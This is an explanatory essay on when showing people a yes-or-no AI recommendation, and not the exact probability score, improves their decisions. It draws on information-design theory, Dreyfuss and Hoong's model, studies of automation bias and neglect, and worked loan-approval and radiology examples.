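# Replacing an AI's score with a yes-or-no recommendation: when less information improves human decisions

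## What it means to coarsen an AI score, and why it should not help

Many organisations use an AI to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether an X-ray shows disease, and leave the final decision to a person. Whoever sets up the system chooses whether that person sees the exact probability or only a band, such as "above 50%". Replacing the exact probability with a band is called coarsening, and coarsening into two bands amounts to giving a yes-or-no recommendation. The band carries less information than the probability, so a person who reasons correctly can never decide better with it. But people often give AI advice too much or too little weight, and a coarse message can sometimes offset that error. Coarsening led to better decisions than the exact probability in one trial with loan specialists, but not in a larger trial on fact-checking.

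Suppose a bank's AI estimates an 80% probability that a loan applicant will repay on time. A loan officer reads the file, notices that the applicant has changed jobs twice in a year, and must approve or deny the loan. If the officer's screen shows "80%", the officer knows how strongly the AI's estimate favours approval. If it shows only "above 50%", the officer can't tell whether the estimate is 51% or 99%. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) models this decision, and most of the terms below come from that model, under simpler names.

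### Terms and notation

The designer is whoever decides what the AI shows, which here is the bank. The decision-maker is the officer, who sees the AI's message and makes the final decision.

The AI's score, x, is its probability that the answer is yes, which in this example means that the applicant repays. A score is calibrated if it matches how often applicants actually repay. For example, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay. Calibration is weaker than accuracy. An AI that gave every applicant the bank's overall repayment rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell which applicants are more likely to repay.

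The decision-maker's own evidence, h, is whatever the officer learns about the case apart from the AI's message. Some of it may duplicate what the AI used. Residual information is the part of h that still helps predict repayment once the officer knows the score. An officer whose only source is a file the AI also processed may have plenty of evidence but no residual information.

The threshold, t, is the score at which a binary message changes from no to yes. The AI-only threshold, which is especially important in the theory, is the score above which approval would be the best decision for someone who knew only the score. If a bad loan costs the bank c and a good one earns it g, approving a loan with score x pays when xg > (1 − x)c, or x > c/(c + g). The AI-only threshold is therefore 0.5 when c and g are equal, and 0.8 when c is four times g. The examples here keep c and g equal.

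Finally, the Bayesian benchmark is the set of decisions that someone would take who combined x and h correctly, by the rules of probability.

### Blackwell's result

In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. He called any procedure that yields evidence about an unknown state an "experiment". In *Comparison of Experiments*, he used a definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the stakes, it can achieve every level of risk the other can. He showed that an experiment is always at least as informative as a blurred version of itself. The converse, that a more informative experiment can always reproduce the other by blurring, took longer to prove in general. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a proof that also covers experiments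 with infinitely many outcomes. Only the first, easier result is needed for coarsening, because grouping scores into bands is a form of blurring.

An officer who sees "80%" can work out that the other screen would have shown "above 50%", and can act on that alone. Any decision rule the officer could use with the coarse message can therefore also be used with the score, so an officer who picks the best rule cannot do worse with the score.

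Suppose that half of all applicants repay, and that the AI gives four scores, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, equally often. If people see only whether a score is above or below 0.5, "above" means an average repayment probability of 0.7 and "below" means 0.3. *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a set of QuantEcon lecture notes, explains that when there are two possible states, better information spreads a person's beliefs further apart around the same average. Coarsening reduces that spread, and in this example it narrows a correct reasoner's beliefs from a range of 0.2 to 0.8 to a range of 0.3 to 0.7.

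Now suppose the officer finds something in the file that is three times as common among people who default as among people who repay, and that is independent of the score given the outcome. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the applicant will repay. Dividing by three gives 4 to 3, or 57%, so the officer should approve. The same calculation for a score of 0.6 gives 33%, so the officer should deny. An officer who sees only "above 50%" has to start from 0.7, which gives 44%, and so should deny both applicants, even though the one with the 0.8 score is more likely than not to repay. Among applicants with a score of 0.8 and this finding in their file, the share of correct decisions falls from 57% to 43%.

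The argument assumes that the decision-maker's own evidence stays the same whatever the AI shows, so it does not cover an officer who reads the file less carefully because an exact score is already on the screen.

### A public rule for turning scores into messages

In economics, information design is the study of how to choose what another person will see. The modern literature starts with *Bayesian Persuasion*, in which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked when one party can change another's action merely by choosing what information to reveal. They applied their results to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople, whose aims differ from those of their audience. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) explains that this framework differs from other models of communication because the party who designs the information can commit to a rule that fixes which messages follow from which facts.

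In the loan example, the bank first announces a rule, such as "the screen will show whether the score is above 50%". Then an application arrives, the AI produces a score, and the rule turns the score into a message. The officer sees the message, reads the file and decides. Because the threshold is public and the bank cannot shift it for a particular applicant, "above 50%" is always true and always means the same thing. Dreyfuss and Hoong see this as one advantage of coarsening, since it changes what people do without deceiving them. They consider only rules in which a higher score never produces a lower message. These range from a separate message for every score, which is full disclosure, to a single message for all scores, which is the same as showing nothing.

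In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, unlike the cases of the litigators and lobbyists, the bank and the officer both want to approve the loans that will be repaid and deny the rest. They differ only in how they update, meaning how they revise a probability in light of evidence. The bank judges outcomes by the Bayesian benchmark, and the officer may depart from it. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that full disclosure is the best rule if the officer updates as a Bayesian, which is Blackwell's result in a new setting. A coarse message can therefore improve decisions in this model only if the officer makes mistakes in updating.

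### Giving the score the wrong weight

The standard way to describe such a mistake is a formula that goes back to the economist David Grether:

posterior odds = prior odds × (AI likelihood ratio)^α × own likelihood ratio

The prior odds reflect how common repayment is among all applicants. The AI likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the AI is to give this score to someone who repays as to someone who defaults. For a calibrated score, it equals the odds implied by x divided by the prior odds. The own likelihood ratio is the same measure for the officer's evidence, and it is correct only if it includes just the information that evidence adds to the score. The exponent α is the weight on the score. The formula is Bayes' rule when α = 1. The decision-maker underweights the AI when α is below 1 and overweights it when α is above 1.

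The application with a score of 0.8 and a blemish in its file shows the effect. The prior odds are 1, the AI's likelihood ratio is 4, and the human's own likelihood ratio is 1/3.

| Weight on the score (α) | AI evidence as the officer counts it | Posterior odds | Probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 | 40% | Deny |
| 1 | 4 | 4/3 | 57% | Approve |
| 2 | 16 | 16/3 | 84% | Approve |

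The officer with α = 1/2 treats a score of 80% as 67% and denies a loan that the benchmark would approve. The officer with α = 2 treats it as 94% and still makes the right decision here, but would not if the file contained a worse blemish. If the blemish were six times as common among defaulters, the correct probability would be 40% and the loan should be denied, but this officer would arrive at 73% and approve it.

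An officer with no evidence of their own would decide correctly under all three weights in this example, because squaring odds above 1, or taking their square root, leaves them above 1. The wrong weight causes errors when the officer has to combine the score with something else, usually their own evidence but sometimes the base rate. If 80% of all applicants repay and this one has a score of 0.4, the right decision on the score alone is to deny. An officer with α = 1/2 gives the score too little weight relative to the base rate, puts the probability of repayment at 62% and approves.

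*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula with a second exponent, on the person's own evidence. It defines automation neglect as giving the AI the smaller exponent and automation bias as giving it the larger. With even prior odds and equal stakes, only the ratio of the two exponents affects the decision, so a single α is enough to describe what people do, though not the probabilities they would state. The paper also proves that overweighting the AI is the more dangerous error. Someone who weights their own evidence correctly but underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction but too little, so seeing the score never leads them to a worse decision than not seeing it. Someone who overweights the AI can adjust too far, and for some combinations of evidence they would have decided better without the score.

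### Counting the same evidence twice

Decision-makers can make a different mistake, called correlation neglect, when they draw on the same facts as the AI but treat the two sources of evidence as independent. Suppose the score is 0.4, and the officer sees that the applicant has a steady salary, which is twice as common among people who repay as among people who don't. If the AI has already taken the salary into account, the probability of repayment is still 40%. An officer who counts the salary again multiplies the odds of 2/3 by 2, gets a probability of 57%, and approves the loan.

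Correlation neglect can also move a belief in the wrong direction, which underweighting alone never does. Imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates the probability of disease at 60%, while an AI that has extracted all the information in the same image estimates it at 30%. The radiologist should come down to 30%. But because 30% is higher than the base rate of 20%, a radiologist who treats the AI's score as independent evidence will count it as further evidence of disease and raise the estimate to 72%.

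### Evidence that people misweight AI advice

The most detailed measurement comes from a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2023 and was revised in August 2026. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without the probabilities from CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

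The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by about 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. AI help improved assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when its score was in the middle of the range. The worsening is hard to explain by correct updating, or by underweighting alone, because extra information should not lower a correct reasoner's accuracy.

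The best-fitting model combined both errors. In that model, radiologists treat the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both come from the same image, and they give the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. At a weight of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 4 counts as about 1.4. The estimated weight on the AI rises to 0.53 in a model where radiologists allow for the overlap, but that model fits the data clearly worse. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and the weights varied considerably between radiologists. Every radiologist who received AI help saw exact probabilities, so the experiment documents errors that a coarse message might correct but does not test such a message.

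People can underweight an AI's score without distrusting the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that online fact-checkers also responded too little to AI scores, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own evidence. They judged the AI's reliability roughly correctly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly a difference in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g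 = −0.27). A decision-maker who met the Bayesian benchmark would not fall short in this way, because they could always copy the AI or ignore it, whichever was better.

The loss was concentrated in experiments where the AI alone was better than the humans alone (g = −0.54). Where the humans were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's help. With bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. To explain the difference, they hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They mention both too much and too little reliance on the AI as causes of the losses, but the pooled figures cannot separate the two.

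In that meta-analysis, experiments that showed people the AI's confidence did not produce significantly better human-AI combinations than experiments that did not. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of displaying confidence, but it does not support the assumption that more detail reliably helps.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar results in an update for generative AI. They had AI agents search for, screen and code the studies, and checked samples by hand. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The update left out simple predictive models, so its figures apply only indirectly to risk scores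 like the one in the loan example.

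## How pooling scores can correct a person who misweights them

A loan officer who underweights an AI's score may deny an applicant scored at 80% and approve one scored at 99%, even when both loans deserve approval. If the screen shows the same "yes" for both, the officer has to treat them alike and may approve both. Dreyfuss and Hoong turn this idea into a theory of which scores a designer should pool, building on earlier work about choosing messages for people who do not follow Bayes' rule.

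### Messages for people who do not follow Bayes' rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of persuasion assumes that the audience updates correctly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) studies a designer who updates correctly but whose audience may not. In one example, a doctor wants what is best for a patient but knows that the patient reacts too little to bad news. The doctor must choose which tests to run so that the patient agrees to surgery when it is necessary. A bank whose loan officers underreact to an AI is in a similar position.

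De Clippel and Zhang's method covers every updating rule under which a person's updated belief depends only on the prior and the correct updated belief. They call the link between the correct belief and the actual one a distortion function. Suppose a test result justifies a belief of 80% and the patient arrives at 67%. The patient must also arrive at 67% after any other result that justifies 80%, whatever other results were possible. They show that this class includes Grether's weighting formula and several models of motivated belief. It does not include correlation neglect.

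When a person updates correctly, a designer can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore plot the designer's payoff against the person's belief and find the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of that curve at the prior is the best payoff the designer can achieve. De Clippel and Zhang keep the correct belief on the horizontal axis but plot the payoff from what the person does at the distorted belief. The rest of the method is the same. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) starts from this result and allows the designer a wider set of strategies.

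A designer never needs more messages than there are actions if the person updates correctly, because merging two messages that both lead to approval gives a message that still leads to approval. Under some distortions, merging such messages changes what the person does. De Clippel and Zhang prove that even then, the designer never needs more messages than there are possible outcomes. A loan has two outcomes, repayment and default, so two messages are enough.

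A designer who doesn't know how people err is less able to correct their errors. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, study a designer who knows only that a person's belief lies near the correct one and who plans for the worst error within that distance. The person in their model estimates a quantity rather than choosing between yes and no. They find that the designer reveals less as the possible error grows, which harms the person. In their simplest example, however, a designer who wants the estimate to be accurate should still reveal everything, so an error of unknown direction gives a well-meaning designer no reason to pool scores.

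### What Dreyfuss and Hoong assume

In de Clippel and Zhang's model, people learn only from the designer's message. Dreyfuss and Hoong also account for evidence people gather themselves, such as what a loan officer learns from the file. Dreyfuss still listed their paper as a working paper in 2026.

The main assumption is that the officer's belief rises smoothly with both the AI's message and the officer's own evidence. This allows for different kinds of mistake. An officer may react far too little to a higher score, for example, but may not treat it as worse news than a lower one. For each message, the officer therefore approves the loan if their own evidence is more favourable than some cut-off, and denies it otherwise. A higher message lowers the cut-off.

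When the designer knows the officer's evidence, Dreyfuss and Hoong also assume that the officer's belief after a pooled message is a weighted average of the beliefs the officer would have held after seeing each score in the pool. The weights need not be correct. If one score would lead to a belief of 40% and the other to 77%, a message that covers both must lead to a belief between the two. The assumption excludes an officer who treats "yes" as near certainty, or who trusts a bare recommendation less than the weakest score behind it. Dreyfuss and Hoong know of no commonly used model that violates the assumption, but people may still react differently to a recommendation than to a number.

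### When the designer knows the officer's evidence

Full disclosure is best for an officer who updates correctly. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if an officer updates incorrectly and the designer knows the officer's own evidence, the best rule is a binary recommendation, which is strictly better than showing the score.

The following illustration is not from the paper. It uses the same even prior odds, equal stakes and independent evidence as the earlier loan example. The officer gives the score a weight of α = 1/2, and so takes the square root of its odds. Among applicants above the threshold, scores of 0.80 (odds of 4) and 0.99 (odds of about 100) are equally common.

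Reader A is the underweighting officer from that example, whose file contains a blemish with own odds of 1/3. At a score of 0.80, A estimates a 40% chance of repayment instead of the correct 57% and denies the loan. At a score of 0.99, A treats the score as odds of 10, multiplies by 1/3, estimates a 77% chance and approves.

Suppose that A sees only "yes" for both scores. Files with this blemish come more often from the 0.80 group, which contains more future defaulters, so 58% of A's "yes" cases have a score of 0.80 and 42% have a score of 0.99. Averaging A's beliefs for the two scores, 40% and 77%, with these weights gives 56%. Reader A still underweights the AI, but the 0.99 applicants raise the average belief just enough for A to approve the 0.80 applicants too. The share of correct decisions in these cases rises from 66% to 74%.

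With a full range of scores, the designer can choose how large a correction to make. Reader A should approve above a score of 0.75, where the score's odds of 3 offset A's own odds of 1/3. But A uses the square root of the score's odds, so A requires a score of 0.90, where the odds are 9. A binary threshold of 0.90 would change nothing, since A already approves at every score that would become a "yes" and denies at every score that would become a "no".

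If the designer lowers the threshold slightly, "yes" also covers a few scores just under 0.90. Reader A's belief after "yes" falls a little but stays above 50%, so A approves loans that A used to deny by mistake. The designer can keep lowering the threshold until it reaches 0.75 or until a "yes" no longer persuades A to approve. Dreyfuss and Hoong's proof follows the same steps, starting at the officer's own cut-off and moving the threshold towards the correct one. The officer now decides correctly at every score the threshold passes.

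How far the threshold can move depends on the distribution of scores. The table shows the results when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Own odds | Weight on the score (α) | Correct cut-off | Officer's cut-off when shown the score | Best binary threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Dreyfuss and Hoong state the proposition for any officer whose beliefs depart from Bayes' rule, but their proof compares two cut-offs, so pooling helps only if the officer's mistake changes a decision. When the file is neutral, the prior odds are even and the stakes are equal, misweighting the score changes no decisions, so pooling cannot improve them.

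### Why overweighting is easier to correct

The last row of the table shows an officer who overweights the AI, for whom the best threshold equals the correct cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a designer who knows the officer's evidence can always correct overweighting completely. The designer can correct underweighting completely only if it is mild enough.

An officer with α = 2 has own odds of 1/3 and sees one of two equally common scores, with odds of 2 and 1/2. When the score's odds are 2, the officer squares them to 4, puts the chance of repayment at 57% and approves. This is a mistake, because the correct chance is 40%. When the score's odds are 1/2, the officer puts the chance at 8% and rightly denies. If a message pools the two scores, the officer puts the chance at 28% and denies both applicants. The share of correct decisions rises from 67% to 75%.

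Setting the threshold at the correct cut-off always corrects an officer who overweights the score. When the file is unfavourable, the officer would deny without the AI, but an overweighting officer who sees the score mistakenly approves when it is only moderately high. A "no" recommendation covers these cases, and because it is bad news for the applicant, the officer still denies. A "yes" covers only scores above the correct cut-off, and the officer approves because they would have approved at every one of those scores. When the file is favourable, the same argument holds with approval and denial exchanged.

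When an officer underweights the score, the designer has to move the officer away from the decision that the file alone suggests. The "yes" must then cover some scores at which the officer would deny, and the pool must contain enough very high scores to outweigh them. In the table, a "yes" for every score above 0.75 would leave reader A at 49%, just short of approval, so the designer has to raise the threshold to 0.77.

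If α is low enough, no threshold works. For example, if the AI never gives a score above 0.99, an officer whose own odds are 1/3 and whose α is below about 0.24 would deny even at 0.99, so no pool contains a score that could raise the average above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong's claim that some binary message helps at every positive weight therefore holds only if some scores are extreme enough to change the officer's mind. This limit could matter in practice, because at 0.26, the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists, odds of 100 count as odds of only about 3.3.

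The correction also depends on how people interpret a pooled message. In the calculations above, reader A averages the beliefs A would have formed from each score, which is how Dreyfuss and Hoong model misweighting. An officer could instead apply the weight of 1/2 to the "yes" as a whole. In the two-score example, a "yes" should multiply the odds by about 8.5. With a weight of 1/2, it multiplies them by the square root of 8.5, or 2.9, which raises odds of 1/3 to a belief of 49%. Reader A would then deny both applicants, and accuracy would fall from 66% to 26%.

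The proposition holds for both ways of handling the message, because both satisfy the weighted-average assumption, but the best threshold differs. With evenly spread scores, it is 0.80 for an officer who discounts the message as a whole and 0.77 for one who averages. A designer who is wrong about how people read "yes" can choose a threshold that leads to worse decisions than showing the plain score.

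### One threshold for many different files

A bank rarely knows what an officer has noticed in a particular file. Dreyfuss and Hoong doubt that a designer could collect this information and adjust the threshold for every case, and officers' reports would be noisy even if they had no reason to distort them. The bank then needs a single threshold for all files, and there is no longer a guarantee that some binary message will lead to better decisions than the score.

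Pooling can also make decisions worse, as it does for reader B. B also has a weight of 1/2, but B's file contains a worse blemish, with own odds of 1/6. The two readers could be the same officer on different days. When shown the scores, B correctly denies at 0.80 and approves at 0.99. A pooled "yes" leaves B's estimate at 38%, so B denies both, which is a mistake at 0.99.

| | Reader A (own odds 1/3) | Reader B (own odds 1/6) |
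|---|---|---|
| Belief at 0.80 (correct belief) | 40% (57%) | 25% (40%) |
| Belief at 0.99 (correct belief) | 77% (97%) | 63% (94%) |
| Belief after a pooled "yes" | 56% | 38% |
| Accuracy when shown the scores | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy after a pooled "yes" | 74% | 41% |

Pooling raises reader A's accuracy by 8 percentage points but lowers reader B's by 31. B loses so much because B now turns away the applicants scored 0.99, almost all of whom would have repaid. If every "yes" case goes to a reader like A or B, pooling improves the total only when about 79% or more of the cases go to readers like A.

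The bank can avoid harming B by raising the threshold above 0.80. Only the 0.99 applicants then get a "yes", and both readers approve them. The 0.80 applicants get a "no", and both readers deny them. These are the decisions A and B make when they see the scores, so raising the threshold also removes the benefit to A.

### The adherence range

Reader A follows a pooled "yes" and reader B ignores it. Every threshold divides files into three groups. Whatever the message, the officer denies the loan if the file is bad enough and approves it if the file is good enough. The remaining files fall in the adherence range, the values of the officer's own evidence for which the officer approves after "yes" and denies after "no".

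The width of the range depends on how much weight the officer gives the AI. The next table assumes evenly spread scores, a threshold of 0.50 and equal stakes. It shows the officer's evidence as the probability of repayment implied by the file alone.

| Weight on the score (α) | Files for which the officer follows the message |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 35% to 65% |
| 1 | 25% to 75% |
| 2 | 14% to 86% |

An officer who underweights the AI overrides it more often than someone who weighted it correctly would, and one who overweights the AI follows it too often.

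Changing the threshold has two effects, one of which Dreyfuss and Hoong call the recommendation effect. If the bank raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70, the recommendation for applicants with scores between these values changes from "yes" to "no", and officers within the adherence range switch from approving these applicants to denying them.

The other effect, adherence selection, changes who follows the message. Because a "yes" now covers only scores above 0.70, it is stronger evidence, and officers with fairly bad files begin to follow it. A "no" is weaker evidence because it now covers some good scores, so officers with fairly good files begin to override it. For a correct updater, the adherence range shifts from 25%–75% to 15%–65%.

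At the best threshold, the two effects balance. Write h_low and h_high for the edges of the adherence range, and f(t) for how common scores near t are. In simplified notation, Dreyfuss and Hoong's condition is:

f(t) · R(t) + h_low′(t) · A_yes(t) + h_high′(t) · A_no(t) = 0

R(t) measures the recommendation effect. It is the payoff from approving applicants with a score of exactly t, added up over all files within the adherence range. A_yes(t) is the payoff from approving "yes" applicants whose files lie at the lower edge of the range, and A_no(t) is the payoff from approving "no" applicants whose files lie at the upper edge. h_low′(t) and h_high′(t) are the rates at which the lower and upper edges move as the threshold rises.

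For a correct updater, both A terms are zero. An officer at the edge of the range is indifferent between approving and denying, and when a correct updater is indifferent, both decisions have the same expected profit. Selection matters only because biased officers are indifferent at the wrong point. When an underweighting officer with a bad file is indifferent after a "yes", approval would be profitable, so the bank gains by drawing more such officers into the range. When an underweighting officer with a good file is indifferent after a "no", approval would lose money, and a higher threshold leads more of these officers to approve. If scores, files and stakes are all symmetric, this gain and loss cancel at a threshold of 0.50. Readers A and B both have unfavourable files, so in their example nothing offsets the effect at the lower edge.

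### Why the AI-only threshold is approximately best

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under certain conditions, the best binary threshold lies close to the AI-only threshold. This helps a designer because the AI-only threshold depends only on the stakes. A bank can calculate it without knowing what its officers see in their files or how they misweight the AI.

The AI-only threshold is the score at which approving every applicant would, on average, neither gain nor lose money. If the officers who follow the message have typical files, approving their applicants at that score also breaks even on average, so R(t) is close to zero. If the edges of the adherence range barely move when the threshold changes, the selection terms are close to zero as well. When both conditions hold, the overall payoff has almost no slope at the AI-only threshold, so the best threshold must be close to it.

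More precisely, the proposition has two conditions, both of which need to hold only at the AI-only threshold:

- At each edge of the adherence range, the speed at which the edge moves multiplied by the density of files there is at most ε. Either the edges move slowly or few files lie near them.
- The average payoff from approving at the AI-only threshold differs by at most ε between files within the adherence range and all files.

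The best threshold then lies within Cε of the AI-only threshold. The constant C grows with the stakes and with the highest density of scores, and shrinks as the curve of payoff against threshold becomes more sharply peaked. Dreyfuss and Hoong also have to assume that this curve is smooth and has a single interior peak. Without that assumption, the best choice might be to show no AI message at all.

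They argue that both conditions hold in many real settings. Officers are unlikely to notice the difference between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.52, so the edges should move slowly. Officers who override the message tend to have unusually strong evidence in one direction or the other, and leaving out both extremes should not change the average much unless the evidence is heavily skewed. They also report that, in simulations with many parameters and biases, the best threshold was usually at or near the AI-only threshold.

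Unequal stakes can weaken this argument even when the evidence is symmetric. Suppose that a bad loan costs four times what a good one earns, so the AI-only threshold is 0.80. Suppose also that the officers update correctly and that their own evidence is independent of the score, equally informative and equally evenly spread. At a threshold of 0.80, they follow the message if the file alone implies a probability of repayment between 31% and 86%. This range excludes many more bad files than good ones, so the files of applicants for whom officers follow the message are better than average. Among those applicants, about 85% of those with a score of 0.80 repay, so the bank should approve some applicants with lower scores.

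In this example, the best binary threshold is 0.67. Using the AI-only threshold of 0.80 instead reduces the bank's expected profit by only about 5%, because the payoff curve is fairly flat near its peak. A bank in this position could start with the AI-only threshold and test lower values.

### Whether the best threshold beats the exact score

The result about the AI-only threshold compares binary messages only with one another, so it does not imply that the best of them beats full disclosure. Dreyfuss and Hoong say that whether it does is an empirical question.

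The argument for pooling is strongest when the officer has no residual information, so the correct decision depends only on the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong expect this situation to become more common as AI systems gain access to the data that people use. With equal stakes, the officer should approve every applicant who scores above 0.50 and reject every applicant who scores below it, whatever the officer thinks of the file. The condition that followers have typical files also holds, because files no longer affect the payoff. An officer may still act on the file, for instance because of correlation neglect, and full disclosure does not prevent that mistake.

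Suppose an officer treats such a file as independent evidence with odds of 2/3. When the screen shows the score, the officer approves only applicants above 0.60 and wrongly denies those between 0.50 and 0.60. If the screen instead shows "yes" for every score above 0.50 and the officer follows it, these mistakes disappear. But pooling can hurt applicants whose files look much worse to the officer. An officer who would approve one of them after seeing a score of 0.95 may deny the loan after seeing only a "yes". Whether pooling helps overall depends on how many files are of each kind.

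If the same officer's file does contain independent evidence with odds of 2/3, then 0.60 is the correct cut-off. The officer was right to deny applicants just below it, and following the "yes" for them now causes mistakes instead of removing them.

When a person who misweights the score also has independent evidence, a yes-or-no recommendation does not necessarily improve their decisions. With evenly spread scores and equal stakes again, an officer with α = 2 and independent evidence with odds of 1/3 should approve above 0.75 but, when shown the score, approves above 0.63. Given a recommendation with a threshold of 0.50, the officer approves everyone above 0.50, which is further from the correct cut-off. A threshold of 0.75 would correct this officer perfectly, but the designer could choose it only by knowing what was in the file.

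Underweighting by half gives a similar result. With own odds of 2/3, an officer with α = 1/2 who sees the score approves applicants above 0.69, although the correct cut-off is 0.60. The binary message moves the officer's cut-off to 0.50, which leads to slightly worse decisions than the original mistake. With own odds of 1/3, the officer ignores the "yes" and denies everyone, including applicants above 0.90, whom the officer would have approved after seeing the score. In this setting, an officer with this weight decides better with the exact score than with a recommendation at the AI-only threshold for every file that is not neutral.

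## A test for when coarse messages help: the curve of human accuracy

Whether a yes-or-no recommendation beats the exact score depends on how a particular group of people responds to each. A bank could run trials, but it could never test every way of dividing scores into bands. Agarwal and colleagues propose a shortcut in the theory behind their fact-checking experiment. The bank shows its officers exact scores, records how often they decide correctly at each score, and plots the results as a curve. If one assumption about the officers holds, the shape of the curve shows which ways of dividing scores would improve decisions, including ones the bank has never tried.

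### The accuracy curve

The accuracy curve, V(x), is the share of correct human decisions when the AI's message implies a probability of x. An exact score of 0.7 implies a probability of 0.7. A band of scores implies the average score of the cases in it. For example, if "above 50%" covers equal numbers of applicants with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the message implies a 0.75 probability of repayment.

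The key assumption is that a message affects accuracy only through x. Officers who learn that a score is exactly 0.7 must therefore be right as often as officers who learn that it is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. If so, the bank can calculate the average accuracy of any set of bands:

average accuracy = sum over all bands of (share of cases in the band) × V(average score in the band)

The bank does not need to know what officers notice in the files, whether they give the AI too much or too little weight, or how hard they work, because the measured curve already reflects all of these. Fully modeling the officers' reasoning would require stronger assumptions and probably much the same data.

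Agarwal and colleagues prove that the assumption holds if the message affects both the officer's decision rule and the evidence the officer gathers only through x. An officer meets this condition if they update correctly and their evidence is independent of the score given the outcome. Such an officer still meets it if they read files less carefully when the AI is confident. An officer who misweights the AI according to Grether's formula also meets it, if the weight applies to the probability the message implies.

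### Why the shape of the curve matters

Suppose the AI gives scores of 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, and officers who see these scores are right 60% and 70% of the time. Their average accuracy is 65%. If the bank replaces both scores with a single message, officers can infer only the average score, 0.75, and their accuracy becomes V(0.75). Pooling the scores helps if V(0.75) is 68% and hurts if it is 63%.

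On a graph, the straight line between the points for 0.6 and 0.9 has a height of 0.65 at x = 0.75. Pooling two scores therefore helps when the curve lies above the line between their points and hurts when it lies below.

A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below the curve. When V is convex, grouping scores into bands can lower average accuracy but never raise it. Where the curve bends the other way, pooling scores within that range raises accuracy. Pooling along a straight stretch changes nothing, so if the curve consists of a few nearly straight pieces, a few bands can do almost as well as the exact score.

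Blackwell's result implies that a person's accuracy curve is convex if they reason correctly, their evidence is independent of the score, and their effort is fixed.

### How mistakes bend the curve

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how different mistakes affect V. Half of all applicants repay, the stakes are equal, and the officer's file is independent of the score given the outcome. Based on the file alone, the probability of repayment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

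An officer who sees a score of x approves the loan if the file alone implies a probability above some cut-off, c. The correct cut-off is 1 − x. With files spread in this way, a share 1 − c² of the applicants who will repay have files above the cut-off, and a share 2c − c² of those who will default have files below it. The officer's accuracy is therefore:

V(x) = x(1 − c²) + (1 − x)(2c − c²) = 1 − x + x² − (c − (1 − x))²

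The part before the squared bracket, 1 − x + x², is the accuracy of a correct reasoner. A mistake lowers accuracy by the square of the distance between the officer's cut-off and the correct one.

| Score | Correct reasoner | Weight of 1/2 | Weight of 1/2, and treats scores above 0.9 as 0.9 | Weight of 3 | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.1% | 60% |
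| 0.7 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 73.8% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 84.0% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100% |

Scores below 0.5 mirror those above it, so accuracy at 0.4 equals accuracy at 0.6.

The officer with a weight of 1/2 makes mistakes at every score between 0.5 and 1, yet the curve is convex, so each step up in the score adds more accuracy than the step before. For this officer, showing the exact score is therefore better than any set of bands, despite the bias.

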